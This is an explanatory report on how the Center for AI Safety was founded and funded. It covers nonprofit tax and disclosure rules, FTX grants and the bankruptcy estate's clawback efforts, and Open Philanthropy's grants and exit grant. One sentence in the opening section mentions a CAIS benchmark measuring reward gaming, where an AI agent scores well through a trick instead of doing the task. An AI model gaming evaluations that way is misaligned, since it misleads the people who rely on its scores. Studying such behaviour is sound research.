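# How the Center for AI Safety was founded, funded and organized

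## What the Center for AI Safety is and how such nonprofits are paid for

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit organization in San Francisco that works to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist, and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022. It does its own research, supports other people's research, and argues for safety standards in public and before governments. Like most organizations of its type, it is funded mainly by donations. American law makes part of the record of those donations public and keeps the rest private, including most donors' names.

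### Research, field-building and advocacy

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) states on its *About us* page that its mission is to "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence." "Societal-scale" here means harm to whole populations, up to and including human extinction, rather than ordinary product faults. On its home page, CAIS lists three ways it pursues this mission: conducting safety research, expanding the community of safety researchers, and advocating for safety standards.

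Some of the center's research papers are technical and report experiments on AI models. *CheatBench*, from September 2026, measures reward gaming, in which an AI agent earns a good score through a trick instead of doing the task. Other papers are conceptual and closer to philosophy or strategy. Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It discusses how states should handle AI far more capable than people.

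Field-building means increasing the number and capacity of AI safety researchers. CAIS runs courses, competitions, workshops and fellowships, including a three-month program on AI and society. It also operates a compute cluster, a bank of specialized processors that about 20 outside research labs use for experiments. This access is a subsidy in kind, since many university groups cannot easily afford the large amount of computing that experiments on large AI models need.

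CAIS describes its advocacy work as advising governments and companies and trying to raise public awareness. Its best-known advocacy is a short public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Little of this work necessarily counts as lobbying, which legally means trying to influence legislation. A separate corporation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, exists for lobbying.

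CAIS says it chooses projects by estimating the expected impact of each idea, piloting the most promising, and comparing the results with the forecast before expanding or dropping the project. Donors have no formal role in this process, but each pilot needs funding, and a project that no donor will support is hard to expand even if its pilot went well.

### Charities, donors and kinds of grant

An organization becomes a nonprofit under state law but is exempted from income tax under federal law, and most of the rules that affect CAIS's money are federal. CAIS is a 501(c)(3), named after a paragraph of the tax code. According to the IRS (the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency), a 501(c)(3) has charitable or similar purposes, can generally receive tax-deductible gifts, may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. The IRS describes a 501(c)(4) as a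 social welfare organization that may make lobbying its primary activity; its donors generally get no charitable deduction.

The deduction makes giving cheaper, since a donor who deducts at a rate of 35 percent gives up about 65 cents for each dollar that reaches the charity. A group that mostly does research therefore has good reason to choose the first form, while one that mostly wants to change laws has good reason to choose the second. Groups that want to do both often set up a pair of organizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026).

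Federal law treats a 501(c)(3) charity as a private foundation unless it proves that it qualifies as a public charity, usually by showing broad public support. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company and gives it to other organizations. Because few people control it, Congress regulates it more closely than a public charity. For example, it must pay out a certain amount each year, and it owes a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying. CAIS is a public charity, and its funders can include private foundations.

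Foundations usually give money as grants, after their staff have assessed the recipient and recommended an amount. Individuals can donate directly. In *Help us mitigate AI risks*, the Center for AI Safety advertises a donation portal that accepts cash, stock and cryptocurrency. US donors can deduct their gifts to the extent the law permits.

A donor-advised fund, which falls between the two, is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor, into which a donor pays money. The IRS explains that the sponsor then has legal control of the money, and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising where it should go. Sponsors usually follow the advice. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately, but no general rule sets a deadline for the money to leave the account. Daffy's *Center for AI Safety, Inc* page shows both steps. Someone who donates there makes an irrevocable gift to Daffy's own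 charitable fund and recommends that the fund pass the money to CAIS.

Grants also differ in their terms. A recipient may spend a general support grant on any of its work, including salaries, rent, or research planned after the grant was made. A project grant pays for something specific, such as a fellowship or a set of computers. Charities tend to prefer general support because it is more flexible. Funders like project grants when they value one program more than the organization around it, or when they want to be able to check what their money paid for.

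This distinction is useful for judging a donor's influence, but it is easy to rely on it too much. A project grant pays for a particular piece of work that the funder has approved, which seems more directive than general support. If the charity would have done that work anyway, though, the grant frees other money and has the same effect as general support. General support is legally hands-off, but a charity that depends on one large general grant has every reason to consider what the funder will think at renewal, and the grant's title would not show this.

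### What a Form 990 shows

The main public record of a charity's finances is Form 990, an information return that the charity files with the IRS every year. It covers income, spending, assets, and the names and pay of the people in charge. Schedule C covers lobbying and campaign activity, and Schedule R covers related organizations, so the form can show ties between a charity and its lobbying arm. An organization that fails to file for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption. Anyone may ask to see the last three years' returns. The IRS also publishes them, and the news organization ProPublica hosts many of them.

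The form can mislead a reader who takes it as a current record of money in and money out. A charity that keeps its books by the calendar year has until mid-May to file and can extend that to mid-November, so a gift from January 2025 may not appear in a public return until late 2026. Under accrual accounting, a charity also generally records an unconditional pledge as income when the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years. One large pledge can therefore make income look high in one year and low in the following years, even if donors are just as generous as before.

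A charity lists its large contributors on Schedule B. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), it must give their names and addresses to the IRS but need not disclose them to the public. The public can see the amounts, unless some detail would clearly identify the giver. A reader may therefore learn how much each contributor gave, and whether it was in cash or stock, without learning who the contributors are.

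Even this anonymous list leaves out some sizeable donors. The basic threshold is $5,000 a year. For a charity that meets the main test of public support, which requires about a third of its support to come from the public, the threshold rises to 2 percent of the year's contributions if that is higher. In the IRS's example, a charity with $700,000 in contributions lists only donors of more than $14,000 and leaves out someone who gave $11,000. For a charity with $10 million in contributions, the threshold would be $200,000.

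The rules for a 501(c)(4) are looser. It must keep a record of its contributors' names and give them to the IRS if asked, but it does not report them on the form. Private foundations' lists of contributors, by contrast, are public.

The Buckeye Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Ohio, argued that the requirement to name donors to the IRS violated its First Amendment rights. In late November 2026, a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for the IRS. Brunson (2026), in *The Buckeye Institute and Donor Disclosure*, interprets the majority's decision as motivated by fairness, because the institute wanted tax exemption and deductible gifts without the reporting that comes with them. The names still go only to the IRS, not to the public. States have less power to require this disclosure. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their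 substantial donors to the state in order to register there. The rule would otherwise have applied to a San Francisco charity like CAIS.

The form may soon change, though not in a way that would help much here. The government announced a revision in April 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding* presents it as a way to get clearer reporting of government grants, government contracts and fiscal sponsorship (an arrangement in which a charity takes in money for a project that has no tax exemption of its own). Experts quoted in eJewishPhilanthropy's *What do looming changes to 990 Forms mean for nonprofits?* expected that funders would still be able to hide their donations.

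Because the recipient's return reveals so little, the giver's filings are often better evidence. Suppose a wealthy person wants to send $1 million to CAIS. If she writes a check, her name goes to the IRS, but no public filing has to connect her to the gift. If her private foundation makes the grant, the gift can be traced to her because the foundation's own return, Form 990-PF, names CAIS and the amount. If she uses a donor-advised fund, the sponsor's Form 990 lists CAIS among the hundreds or thousands of organizations it paid that year, but does not reveal whose account the money came from.

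Some funders also voluntarily publish their grants, often with a paragraph on the purpose. These pages are the richest source on CAIS's money, but they make the funders who publish look like its only supporters. CAIS does not supply the missing information. In its *Privacy Policy*, it promises not to share donor information with other organizations, as charities commonly do.

### Effective altruism and the main funders

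The main funders in CAIS's early history all have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and then do it. The movement took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and donors in Britain and the United States. Its followers have funded malaria nets, cash transfers, work on the treatment of farm animals, and efforts to prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or the loss of control over AI. Critics object, among other things, that the focus on preventing catastrophes draws attention and money away from harms people suffer now.

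Open Philanthropy, CAIS's largest known early backer, is a grantmaker that advises donors on where to give. It has mostly directed the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly because it now works with many donors besides its first (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). In the same reorganization, it replaced its single grants database with separate selections of featured grants for each fund, which makes its past giving harder to survey.

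Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are "important, neglected, and tractable." CAIS calls AI safety "highly neglected" and ranks its projects by expected impact. Both set priorities in the way effective altruism teaches. This is weak evidence that either influenced the other, because a funder with firm views on what matters tends to pick recipients who already hold them, which can make the recipients look obedient.

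Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and later invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), among other routes. Most of SFF's money comes from Tallinn, and it asks panels of evaluators to compare applicants and recommend grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*, an entry in a third-party database, lists him as the source of a 2024 grant to CAIS through SFF. Tallinn also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper on what should count as human-level AI, with Hendrycks and some thirty others.

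Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. He had said that he meant to give away most of his fortune on effective altruist principles. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and its recipients faced a possible clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money that the failed company paid out before it collapsed.

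## The founding in 2022 and the money from FTX

Hendrycks and Zhang set up CAIS in the spring of 2022, two months after the FTX Future Fund launched. The new charity received FTX money almost immediately. By November FTX was bankrupt, and within a year its new managers were asking CAIS to account for at least $6.5 million.

### From a Berkeley doctorate to a nonprofit

Hendrycks came to AI safety through academic machine learning. He took his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks*. He was already well known in the field for tools that other researchers had adopted. These included the GELU activation function, a small mathematical step inside a neural network that became the default in models such as GPT-3, and MMLU and MATH, two tests that AI companies used for years to compare their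 language models. Open Philanthropy, CAIS's largest known early backer, had helped pay for his research through a fellowship before he founded CAIS.

Several of the people around Hendrycks in 2022 had worked with him before. Andy Zou and Mantas Mazeika had worked with him on MMLU. Thomas Woodside wrote with him and managed the group's first summer course. Zhang's background was in student organizing, and there is much less public information about him than about Hendrycks. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a summary of the charity's tax data, lists Zhang as co-founder with no pay for 2022.

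The founders do not seem to have published a direct explanation of why they wanted a nonprofit and not a faculty job or a post at an AI company. The closest is *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Woodside and Hendrycks began in May 2022. They complained that some existing safety research was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on what the problems were or what would count as solving them. Such work is hard to hand to large numbers of newcomers. They also complained that other safety research made AI systems more capable, so recruiting many researchers to do it could be dangerous. They proposed to rely on the established habits of machine learning research, an approach they said some of them had been developing in academia for several years.

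This suggests a case for a nonprofit, though the founders did not state it. If the shortage is of ordinary machine learning researchers who work on safety, an organization that can pay students and run competitions may do more than another university laboratory. Universities were not filling the gap. Woodside, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, which announced their summer course, that they did not think any university devoted multiple weeks to AI safety. A company would have offered more computing power, but also a reason to make its products more capable.

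Cause IQ says the corporation was formed in April 2022. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* places the founding after Hendrycks's doctorate, but the two must have come close together, since the course announcement of 4 May still describes him as at UC Berkeley. The announcement does not mention CAIS. The group was using the name by September, when *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*, a notice for the autumn version of the course, credited CAIS with running the summer one.

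The IRS recognized CAIS's tax exemption in January 2023, nine months after CAIS formed. Gifts from 2022 can still qualify for a deduction, because the IRS normally backdates the exemption to a charity's formation if the charity applies within 27 months. All the payments that FTX's estate later asked about came before the IRS recognized the exemption, when CAIS was between one and five months old and had no exemption letter to show a donor.

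### What FTX paid

The earliest public trace of FTX money is an acknowledgement in the course announcement, where Woodside, Hendrycks and colleagues thank the FTX Future Fund's regranting program for paying for the course. Regranting was one way FTX gave money away fast. According to *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a post from the blog Aceso Under Glass, regrantors chosen by FTX could award its money as they saw fit, and FTX checked their choices only lightly. The post puts FTX's explicitly philanthropic spending at $190 million from 2021 on. Nick Beckstead, who headed the Future Fund, later took a job at CAIS.

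In a comment under the announcement of the course, its organizers said they had seen a need for it only a few weeks earlier. It ran for nine weeks from 20 June and paid undergraduates a stipend of $4,500 for finishing. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated, so the stipends came to about $284,000 at most. Even with teaching and administration added, the course can account for only a small part of the $6.5 million.

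Press reports do not break down the rest by purpose. They also do not make clear whether the total includes the course grant, because a regrantor's award and a direct grant from the FTX Foundation might have come through different accounts. The total comes from FTX's lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) gives it as "at least $6.5 million" in 2022, and "at least" suggests that the lawyers were not sure they had found everything.

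FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars of customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023), some researchers never received money that the Future Fund had promised them, while others were trying to pay back grants before a court could order them to.

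### The motion of October 2023

John J. Ray III, who took over as FTX's chief executive after the collapse, began tracing the company's payments. On 25 October 2023, his lawyers asked the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware for a subpoena against CAIS to obtain records of the payments and any related contracts.

PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reports the account given by FTX's lawyers. FTX paid CAIS between May and September 2022. Lawyers for the two sides spoke by phone on 22 August 2023 and exchanged emails from 2 to 6 October without reaching agreement. On 10 October FTX sent a formal request for further talks, and CAIS did not reply. FTX's lawyers wrote that CAIS had "rejected" requests for a voluntary accounting.

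CAIS had not answered PYMNTS's request for comment when the article was published, and no later statement by CAIS about the dispute has come to light. The claim that CAIS refused therefore rests on its opponent's word, in a document written to persuade a judge. The record of calls and emails also looks less damning because any motion for this sort of examination will list failed conversations. Delaware's bankruptcy court expects the party seeking the examination to confer with the other side first and to tell the court that it did.

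A charity may also have an innocent reason to refuse. A voluntary account of what it received, when, and under what terms would save the estate much of the work of investigating, and the estate may use the account in a lawsuit. A careful lawyer might well advise waiting for a subpoena, because the charity could then argue about its scope. Declining to give an accounting is also different from declining to return the money, and press accounts of the motion do not report that FTX had asked for repayment.

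### How a clawback reaches a charity

When a company fails, its creditors share what is left. Anything the company gave away shortly beforehand makes their shares smaller, so the Bankruptcy Code lets the estate undo, or "avoid," certain earlier transfers. Once a court has avoided a transfer, section 550 entitles the estate to recover the property, or its value, from whoever received it. Having already spent the money is not in itself a defense.

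One route is to show that the payment was a preference. A preference is a payment on an existing debt that the company made while insolvent and within 90 days of its filing, and that left the creditor better off than it would have been in a liquidation. For insiders, such as directors and their relatives, the period is a year. In FTX's case the 90 days began on 13 August 2022, so some of CAIS's money may fall within them. But a gift does not normally pay off a debt, so a preference claim would make sense only if FTX had signed a binding grant agreement and was paying in installments, which the contracts would show.

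A fraudulent transfer claim is the more serious threat to a charity, which can face one even if it did nothing fraudulent. The estate can prove actual fraud by showing that the company made the payment with intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. It can prove constructive fraud without showing bad intent by anyone, if the company received less than reasonably equivalent value in return and was insolvent at the time or in one of a few similar conditions.

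A donor does not get equivalent value for a donation, so the main issue left to dispute was solvency. The estate had a strong position there too. In a suit against the exchange Binance, it argued that FTX's companies were balance-sheet insolvent by early 2021 at the latest, more than a year before CAIS existed.

Federal law lets a bankruptcy estate recover fraudulent transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. Section 544 of the Bankruptcy Code also lets an estate use state law, which in Delaware generally goes back four years. For FTX, those periods begin in November 2020 and November 2018. CAIS received all the payments at issue within about six months before the filing, so they fell within both periods.

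CAIS could argue instead that it acted in good faith and gave value in exchange for the money. A recipient that did both may keep what it received, up to the value it gave. This defense works well for a caterer or a law firm that did honest work for a crooked client, but badly for a charity whose work benefited the world in general. Congress passed a protection for charitable gifts in 1998, after bankruptcy trustees had pursued churches for their members' donations. It covers only gifts from natural persons, not companies, usually up to 15 percent of the donor's yearly income, and it does not stop a claim of actual fraud.

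Charities that received FTX money secondhand are in a better position. The law protects a later recipient that took the money in good faith, gave value for it, and did not know the original transfer was voidable. An organization that only passed money along, with no right to use it for its own purposes, can also argue that it was never the real recipient.

In February 2026 the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware considered several of these arguments in a case against Goodly Labs, a charity much like CAIS. FTX's lawyers describe Goodly as focused on artificial intelligence. It had received $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 that October from FTX Philanthropy, the company's charitable arm, which had not filed for bankruptcy. Goodly asked the court to dismiss the case, but Chief Judge Karen Owens mostly refused in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss the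 Complaint*.

Goodly's best argument was that the money had belonged to FTX Philanthropy, a separate corporation outside the bankruptcy. An estate can recover only property in which a bankrupt company had an interest. Owens accepted that the separation might be a fiction. Bankman-Fried's circle allegedly controlled both FTX Philanthropy and the FTX companies, and funded FTX Philanthropy mainly with customers' deposits. The money also allegedly went from the FTX companies through FTX Philanthropy to Goodly on the same day. On those facts, a court could treat the two steps as one transfer, or treat FTX Philanthropy as the companies' alter ego.

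Goodly also argued that nothing connected its grants to the fraud. The estate's theory was that the donations, taken together, improved Bankman-Fried's reputation, which attracted investors and business partners whose money was meant to replace what had been stolen. Owens found this sufficient at that stage. If the theory holds, it seems to apply to other grantees too, including the Center for AI Safety. It does not depend on what a charity did with its grant, and a prominent new AI safety center would help Bankman-Fried's reputation at least as much as a smaller project would.

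Owens did dismiss the estate's fallback claim against Goodly, for unjust enrichment, but left the estate free to ask for leave to try again. Delaware law usually requires some wrongdoing or mistake by the recipient for such a claim, and the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud. The fraudulent transfer claims survived without that allegation. The ruling did not decide who wins, because a judge has to assume on a motion to dismiss that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Goodly could still dispute them. It also came more than three years after the bankruptcy, long after most charities had had to decide whether to fight.

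### Charities that gave the money back

Effective Ventures (EV), the umbrella organization that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the career adviser 80,000 Hours, made the largest recorded settlement among these charities. Zachary Robinson, interim head of its American arm, announced in *EV updates* in December 2023 that the British and American arms had paid the estate $26,786,503. This was all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American arm paid about $22.5 million, and the British arm paid the remaining $4.2 million.

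EV repaid the 2022 money in full, but the estate agreed not to pursue about $2.7 million more that EV's American arm had received in 2018 and 2019. In a discussion that Habryka started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that the 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and that Alameda's insolvency was much harder to prove for that period. The same commenter thought EV had probably concluded that it had no viable defense for 2022. The terms do seem to reflect how strong the estate's case was for each period.

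EV had a law firm, Mintz, investigate its ties to FTX. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud, but EV still repaid all the money it had received from FTX in 2022. Robinson promised that new donations would not go toward the settlement, because the settlement money had either come from FTX or been set aside with the original donor's approval. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* quotes EV accounts that list Open Philanthropy among the charity's main sources of income, which makes the guess plausible but does not confirm it.

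The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps university researchers who study threats to humanity's survival, also settled with the estate over the return of its FTX funds. It published the outcome on its blog, and a member of the forum reposted the news for the many readers there who had FTX grants of their own to worry about. BERI and EV both told their supporters how they had resolved the matter. CAIS may have resolved it too, but it has not told its supporters how.

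Some recipients paid back less than they had received. GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and sent it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less costs. In May 2024 GiveWell returned $625,000, which was its $750,000 share minus about $125,000 in legal and administrative costs. It paid from its unrestricted funds, and in return the estate would not pursue the charities that had received the money.

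The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022), soon after the collapse, that its $1.25 million grant belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside without waiting for the law to require it, and returned it in 2024, less expenses. ARC acknowledged that this was easy for it because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters ready to replace the money. It thought the question was harder for a group that had already spent the money on work it would not otherwise have done.

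ARC had also reserved the right to change its mind if customers unexpectedly got their money back, and they largely did. By May 2024 the estate expected to pay most of them about 118 percent of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). This weakens the moral case for returning a grant. Many customers still missed the later recovery in cryptocurrency prices, because the court had valued their claims at the low prices of November 2022. But hedge funds had bought many of the claims for a few cents on the dollar, so a charity that repaid in 2024 was partly paying hedge funds. The estate's legal rights did not depend on who would benefit, however, and ARC repaid the money.

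### Whether CAIS repaid

The public record does not show whether CAIS repaid any of the FTX money, and the available evidence is only circumstantial. There are no known public reports of a lawsuit against CAIS, a settlement, or a ruling on the subpoena.

A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that FTX's lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first, writing off only those too small to be worth the cost. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's in-house legal team, quotes the passage, which does not name the nonprofits. CAIS could easily be one of them. The court let the estate settle smaller claims without filing a public motion, so even a multimillion-dollar agreement might not have left an obvious public record.

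Charities that did not settle risked a lawsuit. Lever (2024) reported in *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations* that the estate sued a Berkeley nonprofit for roughly $5 million in May 2024. That November, the estate filed more than thirty further suits within a few days, just before its deadline. The writer Molly White reviews these suits in *Not just one bad apple*. The charitable and research projects she names include SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention and had received $1.2 million, and Manifold Markets, a betting site that had received $508,000 for a charity program. She does not name CAIS, but she presents her charity cases as examples, not a complete list.

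The estate claimed that On Ten Productions, which had received $750,000 for a documentary on the origins of COVID-19, had never made a film. White notes that the company released a 90-minute one in 2024. Since the estate's lawyers missed this film, their account of their dealings with CAIS could also be incomplete.

The deadline for new suits against American recipients passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, another forum post, explains that a charity should be safe after that date unless the estate had already sued it or the two had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the time limit while they negotiate. A demand letter alone would not have preserved the claim.

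According to Cause IQ, CAIS's first tax return shows income of $6.66 million for 2022, spending of $0.82 million and year-end assets of $5.94 million. Assuming CAIS started with nothing, these figures imply that it owed only about $100,000 at the end of the year. It had therefore not recorded a debt of several million dollars to FTX's estate, even though the IRS received the return on 15 November 2023, three weeks after the subpoena motion. Accountants record a disputed claim as a debt only if they think a loss is probable and can estimate it. Apparently, either CAIS did not think the claim met both conditions at that point, or the FTX money was never in its accounts.

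FTX may not have supplied nearly all of the $6.66 million in income on the return, even though that figure is close to FTX's $6.5 million. Cause IQ also lists an undated general support grant of $5.16 million from Good Ventures. If that grant also belongs to 2022, the return cannot include both sums in full, and some of the FTX money may have gone through another organization that held it on CAIS's behalf.

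It seems unlikely that the estate forgot about CAIS. It had identified the payments, hired lawyers to recover them and gone to court for the records, and it later sued other recipients over less than a tenth as much. The best guess is that the two settled privately. The main alternative is that they signed a tolling agreement and are still negotiating. If CAIS settled on the same terms as EV, it would have repaid the full $6.5 million, which was more than its total assets at the end of 2022. If the estate accepted half, as it did from GiveWell, CAIS could have paid from those assets.

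## Open Philanthropy's four grants and its exit

In November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5.16 million grant to CAIS. Three more grants followed over the next eleven months. The last was an exit grant, which gives a charity time to replace a funder that is leaving. Neither Open Philanthropy nor CAIS seems to have explained publicly why the funding ended.

### Four grants in eleven months

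Open Philanthropy and its main funder, Good Ventures, publish short entries on their grants. The dates below are award dates, but payment may have come later.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy Fellowship, a workshop and NeurIPS prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant, also for general support |
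| **Total** | **$12,485,288** | |

About 89 percent of the money was general support. The exception was the February grant, which was mainly for a research fellowship for philosophers, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. The grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well an AI system withstands inputs designed to fool it) and for prizes at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. That meeting ended in December 2022, two months before the award date, so part of the grant seems to have covered costs CAIS had already taken on.

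The first grant, $5.16 million, was very large for an organization of CAIS's size. CAIS had five employees in 2022, according to Cause IQ, and at that year's rate of spending the grant would have lasted almost five years. Open Philanthropy recommended another $4 million in general support only five months later, so it presumably expected CAIS to grow quickly.

The November date makes it more likely that most of the FTX money bypassed CAIS's own accounts. If CAIS counted this grant as 2022 income, only $1.5 million of the income on its tax return for that year could have come from FTX and all other donors combined.

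But CAIS may have recorded the grant in 2023. Open Philanthropy tells applicants that it cannot legally guarantee a grant until its funding partner formally approves it, which can take a few weeks. A grant recommended in late November might therefore not have become a firm commitment until January, in which case FTX could have supplied nearly all of CAIS's income for 2022.

Tax filings narrow down the payment date only a little. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of funders' returns, lists both of the larger general support grants under Good Ventures Foundation for 2023. But the foundation's tax year runs from July to June, as its *Return of Private Foundation* for 2022–23 shows, so "2023" can include a payment from December 2022.

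Grantable does not list the February grant under Good Ventures Foundation, although it falls in the same tax year. It does list $1,455,200 that Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds, gave CAIS in 2023, which is only $22,200 more than the February grant. Moskovitz and Tuna have also given through a donor-advised fund at that sponsor, so the February grant probably came through that fund, though the main evidence is that the amounts nearly match.

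### The addition of "advocacy"

Open Philanthropy changed its description of CAIS after the first grant. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes CAIS as doing "technical research and field-building" to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, which repeats Open Philanthropy's text, describes CAIS as working on "research, field-building, and advocacy" to reduce existential risks. The entry for the exit grant uses the same words.

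Open Philanthropy had just paid for a fellowship for philosophers, which explains why its description dropped "technical". The description also added "advocacy". If Open Philanthropy wrote it when recommending the April grant, then it already regarded advocacy as part of CAIS's work, and was willing to pay for it, a month before CAIS published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May 2023.

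Open Philanthropy may also have written the description after making the award. Funders often publish grant entries months after the decision, and by the summer of 2023 anyone writing about CAIS would have mentioned advocacy. The change in the description probably just reflects a change in what CAIS was doing. It does not show that Open Philanthropy asked for advocacy or objected to it.

### How the exit grant worked

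A foundation generally has no duty to renew a grant. If it lets the last one run out, the charity has to find new donors or lay people off. An exit grant makes this less abrupt. The funder tells the charity that it does not plan to give more and pays a final sum to cover some of the bills while the charity looks for money elsewhere. This also helps the funder, because if the charity runs out of money and closes, the work that earlier grants paid for may be lost.

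Open Philanthropy had used exit grants before. It gave Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science works, $300,000 over two years in 2016, and later an exit grant of $150,000, equal to another year at the same rate. In that case Open Philanthropy explained that it had paid less attention to science policy than it had expected, and did not think it could properly evaluate the group's work. The money was to support the group while it looked for other funding. Nick Beckstead, later of the FTX Future Fund and CAIS, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

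Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the grant as "approximately one year of operational support" and gives no reason for the exit. Open Philanthropy uses the same text.

Spread over a year, the exit grant comes to about $156,000 a month. That was well above CAIS's average monthly spending in 2022, about $91,000, but CAIS soon came to spend much more. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile for fundraisers, puts the charity's 2024 budget at around $7.2 million. At that rate, the exit grant would have covered a little over three months.

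"Operational support" must therefore have meant only part of what CAIS did in 2024. Open Philanthropy may have meant salaries, rent and administration, without the compute cluster or the competitions. Or it may have calculated a year's costs from an earlier, smaller budget. Either way, CAIS needed more than $5 million from other sources or savings to run at its 2024 size for a year. It also had to start fundraising early, because a new foundation can take months to assess an applicant.

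CAIS probably had some savings, including whatever was left of the April grant. But if it had to repay all its FTX money, the exit grant would have been much more important to its survival than the $7.2 million budget suggests.

### Late publication and the search for later grants

Open Philanthropy seems to have published the exit grant more than a year after awarding it. In a listing of its grants, the exit grant appears next to one for ARENA, a training program for AI safety engineers. The ARENA grant followed one from July 2024. The exit grant's place in the listing suggests late publication but does not prove it.

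Michael Dickens, an individual donor, reviewed dozens of AI policy organizations in November 2024 to decide where to give. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) wrote that CAIS had received $9 million from Open Philanthropy, citing two grants, and did not mention an exit. That figure matches the two larger general support grants. Dickens also gave CAIS's healthy funding as a reason not to donate to it, apparently unaware that Open Philanthropy had made its exit grant thirteen months earlier.

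No later grant has been found on Open Philanthropy's or Good Ventures' own pages. The 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's page on the first grant links to the other three in the table but to no further grant to CAIS. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, lists only selected grants, so the lack of a later entry would be weak evidence that it made no grant in 2026.

Impala lists Good Ventures Foundation among CAIS's 2025 funders, which does not quite fit with the exit. This could be a new grant, but it is more likely the exit grant, paid or reported late. Grantable's list of grants from 2023 and 2024 does not include the exit grant, although a payment made soon after October 2023 should appear there if the data are complete.

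### Possible reasons for the exit

Open Philanthropy continued to fund AI safety after it stopped funding CAIS. Its later grants include $2 million to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, for work on AI safety, and $6 million to the RAND Corporation, whose president directed the money to a center on technology and security policy. In the case of Future of Research, by contrast, the funder had lost interest in the field. Something about CAIS, or about its position among the organizations competing for the same money, must have contributed to Open Philanthropy's exit.

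Open Philanthropy may have stopped funding CAIS because its standards tightened. After FTX collapsed, it paused most new "longtermist" commitments, its term for work aimed mainly at protecting the long-run future, including AI safety. When it resumed in early 2023, it applied a stricter standard. According to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, only about 40 percent of the dollars it had given to longtermist work over the previous 18 months would have clearly qualified. Many existing grantees must have been at risk of losing funding. But Open Philanthropy recommended almost $5.5 million for CAIS in February and April 2023, after the change. The stricter standard could explain the exit only if Open Philanthropy's opinion of CAIS also fell, or if it had largely settled those two grants before the standard applied.

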